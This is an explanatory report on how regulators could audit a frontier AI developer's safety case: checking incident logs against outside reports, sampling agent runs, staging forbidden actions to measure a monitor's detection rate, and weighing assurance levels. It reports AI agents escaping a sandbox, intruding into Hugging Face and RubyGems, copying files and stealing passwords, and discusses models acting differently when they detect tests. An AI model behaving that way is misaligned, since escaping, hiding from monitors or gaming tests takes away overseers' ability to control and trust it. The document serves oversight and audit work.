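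Nuclear regulators have already had to deal with audits that create security risks, since an audit of a plant's cybersecurity produces a list of its weak points. Stolen reactor drawings don't give the thief a reactor, but a thief with enough computers can run an AI model from its stolen weights. If an audit needs the weights, the auditor should therefore work on the developer's premises. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests tiers of access, secure "clean rooms" and limits on how long and how fast an auditor can retrieve information.

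### Checking the log against outside sources

An auditor who reads only the developer's log will miss incidents that the developer overlooked or decided to leave out. The Standard reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages. An auditor should also collect incident reports from victims, security researchers and the press, and check whether each incident appears in the log.

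Court cases can give an auditor more incidents to check against a developer's log. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and the company may dispute many of them. An auditor can still look for all 80 in OpenAI's log and ask why any are missing.

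A regulator could also use the overlap between the log and the outside reports to make a two-list estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. The estimate would probably be too low, because outsiders mostly hear about agents that reach outside computers. When an agent copies an employee's files inside the company, there is no outside victim to report it.

For these cases the auditor can use records that other departments keep for their own purposes. Somebody usually asks the IT department to fix an internal system that an agent has damaged, and may have to reset a password that an agent has stolen. The crash of OpenAI's software store on 5 July would presumably have left such records even if the security team had logged nothing. These records are less independent than Hugging Face's were, but the people who keep them are not trying to support the safety case.

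### Drawing a sample

Suppose the developer's agents completed a million runs in the quarter, where a run is one agent's work on one task. The auditor picks 300 at random, reads the raw records of each and finds no unlogged incident. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of all runs, or 10,000, could still contain one.

To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, an auditor would need 30,000 clean runs, far too many for one person to read. AI agents can read much faster, but they made errors in the Hugging Face investigation, so if she uses them, she should reread a random sample of their work herself.

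She can also look where incidents are most likely. Suppose 100 of the million runs contain an unlogged incident, and 80 of these are among the 20,000 runs in which an agent could reach outside computers. A random sample of 300 from all the runs has a 3% chance of including any of the 100. A random sample of 300 from the 20,000 has a 70% chance of including at least one. But if she found no incidents in the second sample, she would learn nothing about the 20 in the other runs, so she needs both samples.

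The auditor can stage incidents to measure what share the monitor catches, just as a regulator can plant errors to test an auditor. Real incidents are too rare for either sample to measure this. The auditor might have agents take 60 harmless but forbidden actions, such as opening a decoy file or contacting a server that the regulator controls, without telling the staff who watch the monitor. If 57 of the 60 appear in the log, the detection rate is about 95%. If the log also contains 190 real incidents from the quarter, the true total is about 200, and the monitor missed about 10. With only 60 staged actions, chance alone could put the number missed anywhere from about 2 to 30.

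As with planted errors, the estimate will be too low if real incidents are harder to catch than staged ones.

An auditor needs a complete list of runs to sample from. OpenAI has had something close to one since November, when it launched Control Room, a system that gives every research task its own identifier and requires an approved safety case for any task in which a model acts as an agent. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the company constantly checks for models running outside the system. An auditor should check for them too, for example by comparing the total computing time of the listed runs with the computing time used on the company's machines. A large gap could mean that some agents are missing from the list.

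### Re-running a test

The safety case will include the developer's own tests of its monitor, and the auditor should repeat at least one. For example, she could repeat a test OpenAI has published, in which the company ran the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

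This is useful evidence, but the test is easy because OpenAI improved the monitor after studying the same incident. An auditor could make the test harder by changing the recording before replaying it, for example by rewording the agents' messages, spreading their actions over several days or removing the step that triggered the first alert. If the monitor then misses the attack, it has probably learned to recognise the original incident rather than the general behaviour.

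Some tests are too large for outsiders to repeat. OpenAI describes worst-case experiments that needed infrastructure rarely found outside the major AI companies, so its external assessors reviewed the methods and evidence instead. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could bring their own instruments to a chimney, but an AI auditor may have to use the developer's computers. She can still choose the inputs and watch the test run.

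A harder objection is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. But engineers had written that software, and investigators could find it in the code. A model may learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet reliably find this behaviour by reading the weights. Surprise visits don't help, because the model still receives the test as input even if the developer's staff had no warning.

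OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and blocking a run if the rate is too high. They also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated systems that grade it, so that training does not teach it to disguise that reasoning. When the auditor checks the logging claim by replaying a recording, the agents' ability to recognise tests does not affect the result, because they have already acted and only the monitor is being tested. When she needs to test live agents, she can place staged opportunities to break the rules among ordinary work and compare the results with the laboratory's. If agents break the rules in 2 of 1,000 laboratory tests and 8 of 1,000 ordinary tasks of similar difficulty, the laboratory figure is too low to use in the safety case.

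### Interviewing staff

Interviews can reveal unrecorded events, as they can in older industries, and alerts that staff closed too quickly. The auditor can choose interviewees from the duty rota, starting with those who were on call when the monitor raised an alert that nobody logged.

OpenAI's current arrangements with outside assessors fall short of this. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations, which it calls "embedded assessors". One of them, Apollo Research, can talk freely only to employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI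 replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that no standards exist yet for such assessments.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which gives readers a hint of what is missing. But a regulator should not need the company's permission to report what a witness told it.

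Employees must also feel safe enough to talk. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to its oversight bodies. One had co-led the company's safety cases programme, and another had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say the dismissals left their former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions of events exist. But an auditor who interviews staff shortly after such dismissals should expect guarded answers and offer to hold the interviews away from the office.

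### Finding independent auditors

The auditor in this example understands monitoring systems, can read agent transcripts and has no ties to the developer. Few such people exist. The European Central Bank was also short of experts for its review, but it could draw on the many people who build and check credit models at hundreds of banks.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts only about five frontier AI developers, so an assessor who offends one may lose a fifth of their possible clients, as well as a possible future employer. Assigning auditors at random would stop a developer from picking a lenient one, but it would not create more experts. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of its assessors' teams, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI.

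The institute suggests, however, that because there are so few developers, a government-run audit service could be faster to set up and more independent than a new private auditing industry. A public team of 30 specialists could assign six to each developer. The government would have to pay them enough to stay and set rules on how soon they could work for a company they had audited.

### Recording a finding with a deadline

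Suppose the three staged actions that the monitor missed all involved agents built on an older model, which the monitor did not cover. The auditor's finding should state the fault, the evidence, the repair and what happens in the meantime:

*The monitor does not cover agents built on the older model. It missed all three staged actions by these agents. The developer must extend the monitor to them within 60 days and pass a new test with staged actions that the auditor chooses. Until then, these agents may not use tools that reach outside computers.*

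The requirement in the last sentence is like the binding limits that the European Central Bank placed on faulty bank models. Only a regulator with the power to order a change can impose it. In California, the auditor could at most publish the finding and hope that the developer acts.

One objection is that AI models change faster than anyone can audit them. Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major releases. The ECB's investigations took about 30 weeks (210 days) each, so a developer might release one or two new models during a similar investigation. Banks change their models too, and the ECB assesses important changes separately. But a revised credit model usually does the same job as the old one, while a new AI model may have new abilities.

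A new audit can reuse some earlier conclusions, because some last longer than others. Gomez and colleagues expect checks on a model's own behaviour to go out of date fastest, checks on logging and access controls more slowly, and checks on how the company makes decisions slowest. In the example, a new model would invalidate the 95% detection rate, since its agents may misbehave in ways that are harder to spot. The test of the write-once storage would still hold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every audit conclusion list its assumptions and lapse automatically when any assumption stops being true.

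### From one claim to the whole safety case

A full safety case may contain dozens of claims. An auditor can confirm each one and still be wrong about the case as a whole, because the argument connecting them may have a gap that nobody has noticed.

Even a small doubt about the argument can matter more than the developer's numbers. Suppose a safety case puts the yearly chance of a serious undetected incident at 1 in 10,000. An auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a key assumption is false, in which case the true chance would be 1 in 50. Her overall estimate is

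0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/50 ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900, which is eleven times the developer's figure. Even if the developer eliminated the risk it had calculated, her estimate would fall only to 1 in 1,000. Testing the doubtful assumption would do far more good.

The 5% is itself a judgement, and AI has no long record of losses to check it against. Chemical and nuclear plants have had few disasters too, but they have decades of data on their valves, pumps and pipes. An AI developer can collect data on its monitor just as an engineer tests a valve. But the monitor regularly has to check a new model, while a valve usually handles the same kind of gas, so a failure rate measured on one model's agents may be wrong for the next.

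An auditor should therefore do more than state that the safety case is sound. She can list the evidence she read, the tests she repeated and the assumptions she accepted without checking. Such a list would also make it harder to approve a safety case without reading it, as the independent adviser on the Nimrod did.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can give. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and needs more access to sources such as the model's internals, training processes, computing use, governance records and staff. The last column of the table illustrates what this could mean for the logging claim.

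| Level | What the audit offers | Access for the logging claim |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system, which relies heavily on the company's information | One monitored system, with logs that the developer selects |
| AAL-2 | Less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks | Raw logs, the full list of runs, staff interviews, and records of decisions about what to log |
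| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a check of the full range of relevant systems and processes | Every system on which agents can run, with independent figures for computing use |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can rule out significant deception by the company | Permanent access, and a way to detect hidden agents or a second set of logs |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The worked audit above would come close to AAL-2 for a single claim, but an AAL-2 audit would also cover risks across the company.

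They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet "technically and organizationally feasible" and call for research to make them so. The Hugging Face investigation shows part of the technical problem, because the outside team could check OpenAI's records only against other OpenAI records. To rule out deception, an auditor would need evidence that the company could not have prepared, such as a tamper-proof count of all the computing its machines do, and a way to match that count to the logged runs.

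November's agreements with the embedded assessors illustrate the organisational problem. They allow much more time than the six days that investigators had at OpenAI in August. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert the company's intentions during internal use. Transluce will see safety case documents during a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Each covers an agreed topic, whereas an auditor at the higher levels would have to be free to follow the evidence from one topic to another.

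### What an internal audit function would add

Much can change at a company between external audits, but an internal audit team stays in place. Its members, who may be employees or contractors, check the company's controls and report directly to the board, not to the managers whose work they examine. Gomez and colleagues note that such teams are standard in listed companies and banks, but there is little evidence of comparable checks on company-wide controls at frontier AI developers. The EU's Code of Practice already requires its signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about their risk management to the board or an equivalent body, and an internal audit team could do this work.

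To test the logging claim, internal auditors could stage a few forbidden actions every week and notice within days if the detection rate fell. They could read Slack, join the review of an alert while it was happening, and handle material that the company would never share with outsiders. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the colleague who writes the dissent report examines one safety case before a decision, whereas an internal audit team could check afterwards whether the company did what it had promised in the case.

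Expertise is scarce here too. Gomez and colleagues favour a team that combines a chief auditor inside the company with outside specialists. The chief auditor controls who sees the most sensitive material, and the outsiders make the results more credible.

Reporting to the board helps only if the board can act on the reports. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, argues from limited public information that the nonprofit overseeing the company may lack the staff and access to do so properly. Banks offer firmer evidence that internal checks can be weaker than they look on paper. The ECB found that some banks did not strictly separate the people who validated models from those who built or monitored them.

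A regulator should therefore treat internal audit reports as evidence, not as a substitute for its own work. It could ask for every finding from the past year, repeat a random sample of the tests and check which faults management had not fixed by their deadlines. Suppose the internal auditors warned in March that the monitor did not cover older models, and the regulator's staged actions exposed the same gap in October. The regulator would then know that the company had found the fault and failed to fix it.
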